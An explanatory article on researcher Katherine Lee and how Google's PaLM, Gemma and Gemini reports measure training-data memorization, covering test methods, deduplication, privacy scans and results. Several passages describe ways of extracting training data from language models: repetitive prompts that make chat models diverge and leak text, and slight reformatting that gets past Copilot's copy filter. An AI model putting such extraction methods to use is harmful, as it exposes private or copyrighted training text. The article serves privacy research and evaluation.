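# Katherine Lee and the memorization analyses in Google's PaLM and Gemini reports

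## Katherine Lee's role and the test the reports use

Katherine Lee is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI who studies how much of their training text language models can reproduce, and what that means for privacy and copyright. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. Most of what a model writes is new wording, but the right prompt can make it output a passage of its training data exactly or nearly exactly. Researchers call this memorization. The passage may be somebody's phone number or a software licence that appears on thousands of websites. Since 2022, Google has measured memorization in several of the technical reports on its language models, beginning with PaLM and continuing through the Gemma and Gemini families. Lee worked at Google for most of that time and co-wrote the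 research papers that the reports took their test from.

According to her website, Lee worked at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, from 2017 to 2023, and at Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025. She had studied operations research at Princeton. Before turning to memorization, she worked on a 2018 paper about machine translation systems that produce text unrelated to the source, and in 2020 she co-wrote the paper on T5, a Google language model that many researchers later built on, with eight others. She also runs the GenLaw Center and co-organized the GenLaw workshops on generative AI and law in 2023 and 2024. In *A Case Study*, a set of slides on training data extraction, Lee (2024) gave her position at Google DeepMind as team lead of a group called Attack GenAI.

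### Her name in the reports

PaLM was a model with 540 billion parameters. Google Research's *Katherine Lee* page lists the PaLM report among her publications, and the abstract there mentions a study of memorization at different model sizes. The Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024), which covers a pair of small models that anyone can download, includes her in an alphabetical list of contributors without describing their roles. Two of her regular co-authors on memorization, Daphne Ippolito and Christopher Choquette-Choo, are on the same list. The Gemma 2 report, published later that year, includes the same test and credits Choquette-Choo but not Lee. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) names a Katherine Lee in a randomly ordered list of contributors, without roles, to a project of more than 3,000 people. This may be someone else, since the name is fairly common (the list also has a Kate Lee), but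 the date fits her time at Google DeepMind.

None of these credits connects Lee by name with a memorization section. She may well have contributed to those sections, since she led a team that attacked generative models and the sections cite her papers. But the credits would look the same if she had only given advice or had worked on another part of the models. The selected publications on her website include T5 and the memorization papers but not PaLM, Gemma or Gemini, so they do not settle the question either.

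Lee (2022) ended the slides for her talk *Memorization in Language Models* with a section on impacts. She wrote there that memorization checks had become part of many language model papers, and gave as examples PaLM and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad benchmark from Stanford.

Lee's connection to the reports' method is much easier to document. The memorization section of *Gemini 2.5* cites four papers that she co-wrote. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), supplied the basic procedure of prompting a model with its own training text. The reports took approximate matching from a 2022 paper by Ippolito and colleagues, and the term "discoverable" from a 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues. The fourth paper, by Kudugunta and colleagues, ran an earlier audit of the same kind for the MADLAD-400 dataset. *Gemma* also cites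 all four, and takes its definition of memorization from the GenLaw glossary. This is the work of a group, however, and the citations do not single Lee out from Carlini, Ippolito or the others. *Quantifying Memorization* lists its authors alphabetically, so the order of names does not show who did what.

### How the test works

The test requires a trained model and the text it trained on. In the form that Gemma and Gemini 2.5 share, it goes like this:

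1. Draw a sample of documents from the training data, spread over its different sources. Gemma's testers took 10,000 documents from each source, and Gemini 2.5's took more than 700,000 in all.
2. From each document take a passage of 100 tokens. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the next 50 are the suffix.
3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else, and let it write 50 tokens.
4. Compare those 50 tokens with the suffix.
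5. Divide the number of matches by the number of passages tested. The result is the memorization rate.

This procedure finds discoverable memorization because the prompts are real training text, so only someone with the training data can run it. Extractable memorization is what a person without that data can still get out of a model, and measuring it requires different experiments.

Memorization is exact if all 50 output tokens agree with the suffix, and approximate if the output differs from the suffix by an edit distance of up to 10%. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Neither report gives the unit. The limit would be 5 edits if the testers count in tokens and about 12 if they count in characters, since 50 tokens averaged 127 characters in the training data that Carlini and colleagues used.

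An invented passage shows the two rules at work. To keep the count simple, let every word be one token, which real models do not quite do. The prefix is:

*The Harrow Lane reading room holds parish registers, tithe maps and shipping ledgers from 1740 onward. Visitors need a reader's ticket, which the front desk issues free of charge. Bring one proof of address and one photograph. Readers may use pencils at the tables, and bags must stay in lockers.*

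And the suffix is:

*Staff bring documents up from the basement every half hour until four. Order no more than five items at once, and return each to the desk before you leave. Copies cost twenty pence a page. The room closes at five on weekdays and at noon on Saturdays in the winter.*

Here are four outputs that a model might give after reading the prefix.

| Output | Edits | Exact match | Within 10% |
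|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the suffix word for word | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Copies it, but with "six items", "thirty pence" and "summer" | 3 (6%) | No | Yes |
| Begins "Staff will bring", copies the rest, and reaches the 50-word limit before "winter" | 2 (4%) | No | Yes |
| Explains the same rules in fresh wording | Far more than 5 | No | No |

The third output shows why testers use edit distance instead of comparing the texts position by position. One extra word near the start pushes almost every later word out of place, yet a reader would still call the text a copy. Edit distance counts only the added word and the lost one. The second and fourth outputs show that the test measures wording rather than factual accuracy. The second gets the item limit, the price and the season wrong and still counts as approximately memorized, while the fourth passes on every fact and does not count as memorized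 at all. The test also doesn't measure harm. In her 2024 slides, Lee called memorization neither good nor bad in itself, and illustrated this by setting "To whom it may concern" beside a social security number.

If 12 outputs in a sample of 10,000 match exactly and 6 more fall within five edits, the exact rate is 0.12% and the total rate, including the near matches, is 0.18%. Sample size matters a lot at rates this low. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 passages gives about 10 matches, and chance typically moves that number by 3 in either direction. A sample of 700,000 gives about 700 matches, with a typical error of 26.

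More formally, Carlini and colleagues call a string *s* "extractable" with *k* tokens of context if there is a string *p* of length *k* such that *p* followed by *s* occurs in the training data, and the model produces *s* from *p* under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token, so each prompt has one fixed output. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model produces the number when given the first four words. The later reports call such strings "discoverable" and use "extractable" for what an outsider can obtain. Gemma and Gemini 2.5 set both *k* and the length of *s* to 50 tokens.

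Replacing greedy decoding with beam search, which follows many candidate continuations at once (here 100), raised the share of memorized passages by just under 2 percentage points on average. Changing what counts as a match had a much larger effect. For passages that occur 100 times in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the true suffix, but 32.6% appeared together with their prompt somewhere in the training data. A model that has seen one opening with several different endings can reproduce a real ending and still fail the test. Searching the whole dataset for every output takes a lot of computation, and the researchers kept to the simpler comparison with the true suffix for their main results, as Gemma's testers later did.

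### The findings behind the test

This line of research began with an attack on a finished model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a December 2020 paper with Lee sixth of twelve authors, describes querying OpenAI's GPT-2 and searching its output for training text. Lee's slides show copyrighted text, chat logs and news articles among the finds. Carlini and colleagues later put the total at 600 memorized examples, identified by hand, from a 40-gigabyte training set. The attack proved that GPT-2 leaked training data, but it was a very loose measure of how much, since nobody could tell what the attackers had missed.

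Lee is the first of seven authors on *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, a July 2021 paper that studied repetition in training data as a cause of memorization. Memorized passages tend to be ones that appear repeatedly in the training data. The examples on Lee's slides, mostly advertising copy, had occurred between 6 and 5,497 times. An early abstract on the Google Research page mentions one document with over 200,000 near duplicates in C4, a large collection of English web pages that Google used to train T5.

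The team tried two ways of removing repeats. One deleted any string of 50 tokens that had already occurred elsewhere in the data. The other grouped documents that shared many short word sequences and kept one from each group. The team then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. They had the models generate text without a prompt, choosing each token at random from the 50 most probable. Lee reports that the models trained on deduplicated data produced a tenth as much memorized text. These models also produced less memorized text than the original when the team prompted them with 32 tokens of training text.

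*Quantifying Memorization* followed in February 2022 and measured the rate of memorization instead of searching for individual leaks. It mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. Prompting the largest model with every passage of the Pile would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so the researchers sampled. Because a plain random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, they built a second sample of roughly 500,000 passages, between 50 and 500 tokens long, with 1,000 passages for each combination of length and repetition range. For each passage, the model had to produce the last 50 tokens exactly.

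This revealed three log-linear relationships, meaning that multiplying the cause by a given factor always adds the same amount to the memorization rate.

- **Model size.** A model ten times larger memorized 19 percentage points more of the sample. By the same fit, doubling the size adds a little under 6 points.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it. Text with only a few copies rarely came back, though it sometimes did.
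- **Prompt length.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prefix, and 65% from a 450-token prefix.

These percentages are high because the sample deliberately favours repeated text, so they don't measure the share of the Pile that the models had memorized. To estimate that share, the researchers used a random sample. With passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest model completed the last 50 tokens 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. GPT-2, which had never trained on the Pile, did so 2% of the time, presumably on text that any decent model can guess. Allowing for such easy text, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

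The comparison with GPT-2 also tests whether larger models complete more prompts simply because they are better at predicting text. If that were the reason, a GPT-2 model of similar size should do about as well as the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same prompts. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the repetition-heavy sample, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while GPT-Neo completed 40%.

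*Gemma* describes discoverable memorization as a reasonable upper bound on what a model has memorized. A test with a fixed 50-token prompt doesn't provide that bound, because longer prompts extracted about twice as much from the same GPT-Neo model. Google's rates from the 50/50 test are better read as measures of what one standard prompt extracts. They are still useful for comparing models, as long as the prompt stays the same.

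Carlini and colleagues then repeated the work on other models. T5 learns by filling in missing words, so the researchers asked it to restore the gaps in a passage. Larger versions again memorized more, but the rates were far lower. T5 memorized 3.5% of passages that occur 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Memorization also rose less consistently with repetition. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier for T5 to restore than passages with 159 to 196, and the first group turned out to be mostly blank space.

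They also tested the three models from the deduplication paper. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained with repeated strings removed memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the full text. This threefold reduction is smaller than the tenfold one in the unprompted experiment, so the size of the benefit depends on how one measures memorization. Deduplication stopped helping for passages repeated more than roughly 100 times. The researchers suspected that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some near copies, and that the most repeated texts have the most copies left after deduplication.

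The last replication used OPT, a family of models from Meta. The version with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. Meta had deduplicated OPT's training data, which overlapped with the Pile but wasn't identical to it. Either the careful preparation of the data had reduced memorization, or the researchers were testing OPT partly on text that wasn't in its training data. They couldn't tell which without having that data. Google has the training data for its own models, but each new model trains on a different collection, which makes their memorization rates hard to compare.

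## PaLM and PaLM 2, 2022 and 2023

Carlini and colleagues expected memorization to get worse as models grew, unless developers took steps against it. The largest GPT-Neo model they tested had 6 billion parameters. PaLM, which Google described in a report two months after their paper, in April 2022, had 540 billion, so Google could test this expectation on a model ninety times larger. The report's abstract on the Google Research page lists a study of memorization "with respect to model scale" next to an analysis of bias and toxicity.

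The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the repetition-heavy sample from a 50-token prefix. If the GPT-Neo trend of 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in size had continued, a model of PaLM's size, about ninety times larger, would have gained about 37 points and completed roughly 70%. There were good reasons to doubt this extrapolation. The trend has to flatten at some point because a rate can't exceed 100%, and PaLM trained on a different collection of text, from which Google had removed repeated text. Lee's 2022 slides quote the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, which lists PaLM among the large models with deduplicated training data.

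PaLM's memorization rates are harder to find. The abstract gives none, and *Gemma* includes a small PaLM model in a chart of average memorization rates but doesn't state its rate in the text. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) and *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023) both survey research on memorization, and base their accounts of model size on experiments with much smaller models. None of these works breaks PaLM's memorization down by model size, repetition or type of text.

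Later experiments with other very large models support the expectation that scale matters, though larger models did not always memorize faster. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes giving models of different sizes further training on the same kind of documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the documents, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models from Meta had memorized 47% and 67%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters could reproduce more than 10% of a control set before the experiment began, but it memorized new documents more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorization rises nearly log-linearly with model size, but that memorization rates differ greatly between model families. Even if PaLM followed the same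 upward trend as GPT-Neo, its rates could have been much lower or higher.

### Prompting PaLM with famous texts

In October 2022, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues compared the versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. They also prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They treated the training data of all four models as unknown and chose texts that it very probably included: open-source licences, famous speeches and monologues, the openings of well-known novels, and lyrics of hit songs.

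The researchers prompted the model with the first 100 words of each text and compared its next 50 words with the real continuation. They tried every text in four forms: unchanged, with double spaces, all in lower case and all in capitals. They scored the outputs with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words and short runs of words two texts share. They counted an output as memorized if it scored at least 0.75.

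For GPT-3, the paper gives counts. These are the results for licences and speeches:

| Texts | GPT-3 version | Unchanged | Double spaces | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 licences | Original | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 42 licences | Version 2 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 speeches | Original | 20 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 speeches | Version 2 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 3 |

Novel openings were harder to continue. With unchanged prompts, the original GPT-3 continued 9 of 77 and version 2 continued 7. The high rate for licences fits the earlier findings on repetition, since a huge number of software projects use the same few licences. The two GPT-3 versions are supposedly the same size, so their differences probably come from training.

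Ippolito and colleagues show the PaLM results only in charts, but they write that the larger PaLM memorized much more than the smaller one. PaLM and GPT-3 both still often continued the texts after the changes in spacing or case, though they were least successful with capitals.

This experiment can't supply the rates missing from the PaLM report. The researchers picked texts they expected the models to know, so the share of successful prompts is weak evidence about the training data as a whole. But anyone can look up the start of a famous speech, so the experiment comes closer than Google's own test to measuring what an outsider could extract.

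### Why exact matching undercounts

The PaLM and GPT-3 prompts were part of a larger argument against relying on exact matches. The researchers began with Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, which has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. It completed the function when the researchers put a comment symbol in front of each line or translated the variable names into French.

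They then built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo, whose training data is public. As the model writes, the filter checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the training data. If so, the model has to choose another token. The filter reduced the number of test passages that the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to 4.

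Many of the outputs were still recognizable copies. The model would misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then continue with the original passage.

The undercount also occurs without a filter. When the researchers repeated Carlini and colleagues' GPT-Neo experiment and counted outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75, they found up to twice as much memorization. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that larger models also memorize more under this looser definition. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an article on copyright law, also criticizes exact tests because a single different token is enough for them to miss a copy.

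Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold for approximate matching by looking at examples, and they warn that it can count too much as well as too little. Matches can also overstate how much a model has memorized, because approximate matching does not exclude text that the model could produce by generalizing. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that larger models reproduce more training sequences, but that the share of these sequences counted as memorized generally falls as models grow, once the researchers allow for such text.

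Later Google reports adopted approximate matching but replaced the BLEU threshold with the 10% edit-distance limit. That limit catches misspellings and small changes of punctuation. It would miss text in capitals, and probably text with double spaces, since doubling the spaces in a 50-word passage adds 49 characters to about 300. This matters more for an outsider who can restyle the prompts than for Google's own test, which uses unaltered training text as prompts. Ippolito and colleagues measured edit distance in characters, and Google's testers may have done the same.

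The paper is also one of the few places that record Lee's own contribution. According to its statement of contributions, she led the work on the figures, helped write the text and resolved remaining to-do items. Ippolito, also an author of the PaLM report, ran the GPT-3 and PaLM experiments.

### PaLM 2 and the shared training data

Google published its report on PaLM 2 in May 2023. To compare PaLM 2 with PaLM, Google tested both models on a shared part of their training data. *Gemma* takes the 50/50 test from the PaLM 2 report.

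The comparison uses shared data because a memorization rate depends on the passages tested as well as the model. Suppose two models each reproduce 20% of heavily repeated passages and 0.5% of all others. If heavily repeated passages make up 5% of the first model's training data and 1% of the second's, random samples from each model's own training data will give rates of about 1.5% and 0.7%. The first model then seems twice as prone to memorization, although only the test passages differ. Testing both models on the same passages removes this difference.

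Even with a shared sample, the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a passage that both models trained on may have appeared once in one model's training data and fifty times in the other's. Training schedules also matter. Neel and Chang describe an experiment in which twice as many passes over the data led to three times as much verbatim output, and another in which models were more likely to forget examples from early in training. The shared sample also doesn't measure how much PaLM 2 memorized of the text that only it was trained on.

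The method works only when the models' training data overlap heavily. Gemma's training data overlapped less with PaLM's, so the same comparison gave misleadingly low memorization rates for Gemma. Its testers therefore also estimated memorization across all of Gemma's training data.

The PaLM 2 report also raised the possibility that models memorize more in languages with little training data. A model that sees little text in a language may learn particular passages instead of general patterns. Google's researchers pursued this question later in 2023.

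### MADLAD-400

*MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of web text in 419 languages, with about 3 trillion tokens, and translation models trained partly on it. Lee is the sixth of eleven authors. The paper includes a memorization audit of the 3-billion-parameter translation model.

The standard test doesn't work well for translation. An ordinary language model can continue a prompt in many ways, so a 50-token match is strong evidence of memorization. A translation model has far fewer acceptable outputs, so a match is weaker evidence. In training, the model also sometimes had to reproduce text in the same language, and output copied from the prompt contains nothing the user didn't already have.

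The researchers therefore looked only for text beyond the prompt. They gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether its output continued with the next 50 tokens of the original. For translation between two languages, they allowed for differences in length. If the target text was typically one and a half times as long as the source, the first 75 tokens of output would correspond to the prompt, and only later tokens could count as a leak. They tested 2,000 passages for each language in each setting, using both exact matching and an approximate rule that required 90% similarity by edit distance.

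| Setting | Languages tested | No exact memorization found | Some found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 370 | 257 | 113 |
| Translation between languages | 146 | 130 | 16 |

The model could thus output training text that was not in its prompt, though the test found none in most languages. Finding none in 2,000 passages doesn't rule out a low rate. If the true rate in a language were 0.1%, about one in seven samples of that size would contain no matches. Approximate matching again found more memorization than exact matching. Kudugunta and colleagues suspect that the rates were lower for translation between languages because the task is harder.

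Some languages with little training data had higher rates, but the researchers found no strong correlation between the amount of data and memorization. This is a little surprising, because the training schedule allowed up to ten passes over the text of any one language. It is also hard to say how much the matches matter, because a manual review of the collection had found large amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages examined, and the test counts a memorized verse the same as a memorized address.

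Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, studied the same question in 95 languages and several other multilingual models. In one of these models, the correlation between a language's number of training tokens and its rate of exact memorization was only −0.13, where −1 would mean that less data always goes with more memorization and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They then compared each language only with similar ones, on the theory that a model can carry over what it learns from one language to a related one, such as from Turkish to Azerbaijani. This strengthened the correlation to −0.24 for exact memorization, and from −0.36 to −0.56 for a measure based on the probability that the model gives to the true suffix. These results give some support to the concern about smaller languages, but the effect on exact copying is weak and depends on which other languages the model has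 learned.

Like the PaLM 2 team, Kudugunta and colleagues planted canaries in the training data, which are artificial passages that researchers later try to extract from the model. They made 1,945,631 canaries, about 0.0026% of the training data, by randomly altering real text. The canaries resemble the text around them but are unusual enough to stand out, so the model is less likely to guess them than the phrases used in tests on natural text. Other researchers can also use them to study the released models.

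## Gemma and Gemini, 2024 to 2026

The first Gemma models (2 billion and 7 billion parameters) seemed to memorize far less of the training data they shared with PaLM than PaLM and PaLM 2 models of similar size did. But the estimate for Gemma's whole training set, which the testers considered more reliable, was about the same as PaLM's.

Two such results can both be correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the shared text makes up a tenth of Gemma's training data, and Gemma reproduces 0.1% of it but 0.8% of everything else. A test on the shared text would give a rate of 0.1%, although the rate for the whole training set is 0.73%. Anyone who saw only the first figure would think that memorization in Gemma had been largely solved.

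### Lower rates in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Gemma 2, released later in 2024 in sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, exactly reproduced less than 0.1% of the sampled passages. As with the first Gemma, the rates were higher for code, wiki pages and scientific text. These sources plausibly contain repeated wording, such as licence notices and wiki templates.

Because the sources differ so much, the overall rate depends on how many passages the testers take from each. If 95% of the training data is web text with a rate of 0.02% and 5% is code with a rate of 0.4%, sampling in proportion to size gives about 0.04%, while sampling equally from both gives 0.21%. It is not entirely clear which method Google used. Gemma 2's testers describe a uniform sample of the entire dataset. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a sample spread evenly across sources, yet cites the Gemma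 2 work for its method.

Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and memorized much less than any earlier model in the comparison. The three larger versions had nearly the same memorization rate, and the smallest had a lower one. The effect of size looks milder here than in GPT-Neo, where Carlini and colleagues found a steady rise, but their sample was full of repeated text. Google also trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more data, 14 trillion tokens for the largest and 4 trillion for the 4-billion-parameter version, so size was not the only difference between them.

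The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the rates only in a chart with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. Such a chart can show rates of 1% and 0.001% side by side, but it is hard to read precisely. If the gridlines are a factor of ten apart, misjudging a bar's height by a tenth of the gap between them changes the reading by about a quarter. Doubling the rate raises a bar by less than a third of that gap, so "nearly the same" is only a loose description. Some of the older models in the chart also have no results for approximate memorization. Their totals leave out near copies, so the real fall may be larger than the chart suggests.

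### More near copies for every exact one

As the rates fell, near copies came to make up most of what the test found. For the first Gemma models, adding approximate matches raised the count by about half, to 1.5 times the number of exact matches. *Gemini 2.5* puts the ratio at 14 for Gemini 1.5, and for Gemma 3 it was roughly 24. If all three ratios count exact matches as part of the approximate total, as the first one does, they work out like this:

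| Models | Approximate total compared with exact matches | Exact copies per 100 memorized outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 1.5 times | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 times | 7 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 times | 4 |

*Gemini 2.5* describes this as a continuing trend, but Gemma 2 does not fit it, since approximate matching added very little for that model, and nothing for some sources.

The shift makes exact matching a poor way to compare old and new models, so Google was right to report both the exact and total rates. For example, if an older model had an exact rate of 0.2% and a total rate of 0.3%, and a newer one had rates of 0.005% and 0.12%, the exact rate would have fallen by a factor of 40 but the total by a factor of 2.5.

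The Gemini team calls approximate memorization less severe. That is reasonable for a phone number, which is useless to a stranger if one digit is wrong, but less convincing for a paragraph from a novel, because the novelist would probably object almost as much if two words in fifty were changed.

### Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5

It is unclear whether Google published an audit for the first Gemini models in 2023. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists the 2023 Gemini report among those with a memorization rate, but *Gemini 2.5* leaves it out of a similar list. That omission is weak evidence that there was no audit, because the *Gemini 2.5* list also includes only one of the two general Gemma reports with audits that Google published in 2024. However, the Gemma 2 team also left out the 2023 Gemini report when it listed earlier tests, though it cited the Gemini 1.5 report.

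*Gemini 2.5* uses the methods of the 2024 memorization audit of Gemini 1.5. The newer audit covers the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, which Google groups as 2.X. Its sample of more than 700,000 documents is large enough to measure rates well below 0.1%. The team found that the 2.X models memorized long passages at a much lower rate than Google's earlier large models. Approximate memorization also fell, though near copies made up an especially large share of memorized outputs for 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash, two of the smaller and cheaper models.

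The text gives no numerical rate, so readers again have to estimate it from bars on a logarithmic axis. They can see a large fall, but they cannot calculate how many memorized passages the team found or check whether two neighbouring models differ.

The description also leaves open whether the team tested the models before or after training them as assistants. For the first Gemma, Google tested the pretrained versions, which continue whatever text they receive. An assistant that receives 50 tokens from the middle of a web page may comment on them or ask what the user wants instead of continuing the text. It would then fail to match the suffix even if it had memorized the passage, so the measured rate would be too low.

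### Scans for personal information

A memorized home address matters much more than a memorized licence notice, so Google has run memorized outputs through Sensitive Data Protection since the first Gemma. This Google Cloud service searches text for patterns such as names, email addresses and account numbers, and sorts what it finds into three levels of severity.

The first Gemma models' memorized outputs contained no personal information at the highest level, but some contained possible personal information at the lower two. Gemma 2 also produced none at the highest level, and its testers reported a rate of 0.00026% "of memorized data" for the lower levels. Taken literally, that rate is very unlikely to be right, because finding one case would take about 385,000 memorized outputs. With a memorization rate below 0.1%, the testers would have had to try at least 385 million passages. The figure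 makes more sense as a share of all outputs, which would be one in 385,000.

The scans found no personal information of any severity in memorized outputs from Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2.X models. Earlier Gemini models had produced none at the highest severity level. Both teams say the scanning service ignores context and flags many harmless strings, so their counts probably overstate the true amount. A result of zero is therefore more reassuring than it would be from a narrower tool.

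How much the scan rules out depends on the number of memorized outputs, which Google doesn't give. If 0.01% of the 700,000 Gemini outputs counted as memorized, the scan would have covered 70 texts. Even if 4.2% of memorized outputs contained personal information, a sample of 70 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.958^70 ≈ 0.05). At the 95% confidence level, then, the true share could be as high as about 4%.

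As a share of everything tested, the upper limit is much lower, at about 3 in 700,000, or 0.0004%. But a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens, and 0.0004% of those is 400,000 passages. The real number may be zero, but the scan can't distinguish zero from 400,000.

The scan also covers only outputs that already count as memorized. If a model completed a phone number correctly and then continued with original text, the 50-token output would fail the match and the scan would skip it. The method therefore misses short secrets inside otherwise original text, however large the sample.

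### The divergence test

All these results concern discoverable memorization. The Gemini team also tested what an outsider could extract, using a method based on the 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues. Lee is listed last among its ten authors. In machine learning, the last author is often a senior researcher, though the order alone doesn't show what she did.

Companies train chat models to answer as helpful assistants, which usually stops them from continuing a random web page. Nasr and colleagues showed that this training can hide memorized text without removing it. Certain highly repetitive inputs made a model stop behaving like an assistant, which the researchers called divergence, and some of the text it then produced came from its training data. The first Gemma team cited this finding as a reason to study memorization but measured only the discoverable kind.

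The Gemini team used 3,750 prompts, as in the Gemini 1.5 audit. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time and the 2.5 models about 59%. Responses that did not diverge were often refusals or misreadings of the request. About 0.2% of the divergent outputs matched training data, and the matches were often standard code or web text.

Divergence is therefore common, but it rarely leads to memorized text. If each percentage refers to 3,750 prompts, the 2.0 models diverged about 2,590 times and gave about 5 matches, and the 2.5 models diverged about 2,210 times and gave about 4. With so few matches, chance alone could make the measured rate half or twice the true one. There are also too few to tell whether 2.5 outputs memorized text less often than 2.0 after diverging, or whether private information appears in, say, one match in a hundred.

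An attacker could also send far more prompts. At the measured rates, a million prompts would yield more than 1,000 matches, although many would presumably be the same few pieces of boilerplate. The test also covers only one published attack. A low rate is good evidence about that attack but doesn't show much about others, particularly since Google knew about this one when it trained the models.

### Possible reasons for the fall

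Deduplication is an obvious candidate to explain the drop in memorization, given the earlier experiments on repetition. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google used new filtering and deduplication methods after Gemini 1.5. For Gemma 3, it filtered the training data to reduce the risk of "recitation", Google's word for repeating training text, and adjusted the mix so that low-quality text appeared less often.

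Cleaning the data also changes the test, because it leaves fewer heavily repeated passages in the sample. As in the comparison of PaLM with PaLM 2, the memorization rate can differ even if both models are equally prone to memorize. The benefit is real, but it comes from removing repeated passages from the data, not from a model that memorizes less readily.

Distillation is another possibility. A distilled model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to many possible next tokens, whereas a model in ordinary training learns to predict the token that actually comes next. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position from a vocabulary of about 262,000 and set the target probability of all others to zero.

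If a training document contains the words "the door code is 4417", ordinary training pushes the model towards "4417". A teacher that hasn't memorized the document spreads its probability over thousands of numbers, so the real code may not be among the 256 candidates, and the student learns little or nothing about it. But if the teacher has memorized the code, the student can learn it too. Learning from a teacher would also help explain the growing share of near copies, because a student can learn a document's standard wording but miss its details.

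The introduction of distillation can't explain the later falls in memorization with Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, because Google had already used it in Gemma 2 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 models. A change in how Google used distillation might still explain them.

Neither team trained otherwise identical models with and without each change, as Lee and her co-authors had done for deduplication in 2021. Without such experiments, the published rates can't separate the effects of cleaner data, distillation and a different mix of text. The VaultGemma Team's *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes the fall across Gemma versions to changes in "the training architecture and recipe", a description too broad to narrow down the cause much.

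VaultGemma comes closer to an experiment, since Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model on the same data as Gemma 2 but with differential privacy. This method limits how much any single piece of training data can affect the finished model. At each training step, the team capped the influence of each sequence of 1,024 tokens and added random noise. Roughly, this guarantees that including a given sequence makes any particular outcome of training at most 7.4 times more likely, apart from a tiny probability of failure.

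The team tested about a million passages with the usual 50-token prefix and found no memorization, exact or approximate. All the Gemma models without differential privacy had measurable memorization rates. By the same reasoning as before, finding none in a million is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.0003%. The result also goes somewhat beyond the privacy guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time and is much weaker for text that appears in many sequences, since some documents could enter the training mix up to seven times.

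VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and an older training recipe, so neither cleaner data nor distillation from a newer teacher can explain its result. But it is smaller than any Gemma 2 model and much weaker than ordinary models of its size. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A model that learns less from its data will probably memorize less too. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 performs about as well as VaultGemma and did leak training text. Google can't simply train every model this way because of the loss in quality.

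### Model documents after Gemini 2.5

A month after VaultGemma appeared in October 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card, a short document on how a model works and how its developer tested it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions deduplication and filtering as steps in preparing the data, and gives results for content safety, tone, unnecessary refusals and dangerous capabilities. It contains no memorization rate, no scan of memorized outputs and no divergence test.

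The same card lists data from users of Google's products among the training sources, subject to the company's terms, privacy policy and user controls. A memorization rate would be especially useful here because private messages or documents in a training set pose a greater risk than public web pages. Google may well have measured the rate without publishing it.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) continues the change by omitting the section on memorization that the reports on the first three generations all included. The team still filtered the data to reduce recitation, but the report includes no measurement of how well this worked. It cites none of the memorization papers that Lee co-wrote. Lee, who left Google in 2025, is not listed as a contributor, but there is no evidence that her departure is connected to the missing section.

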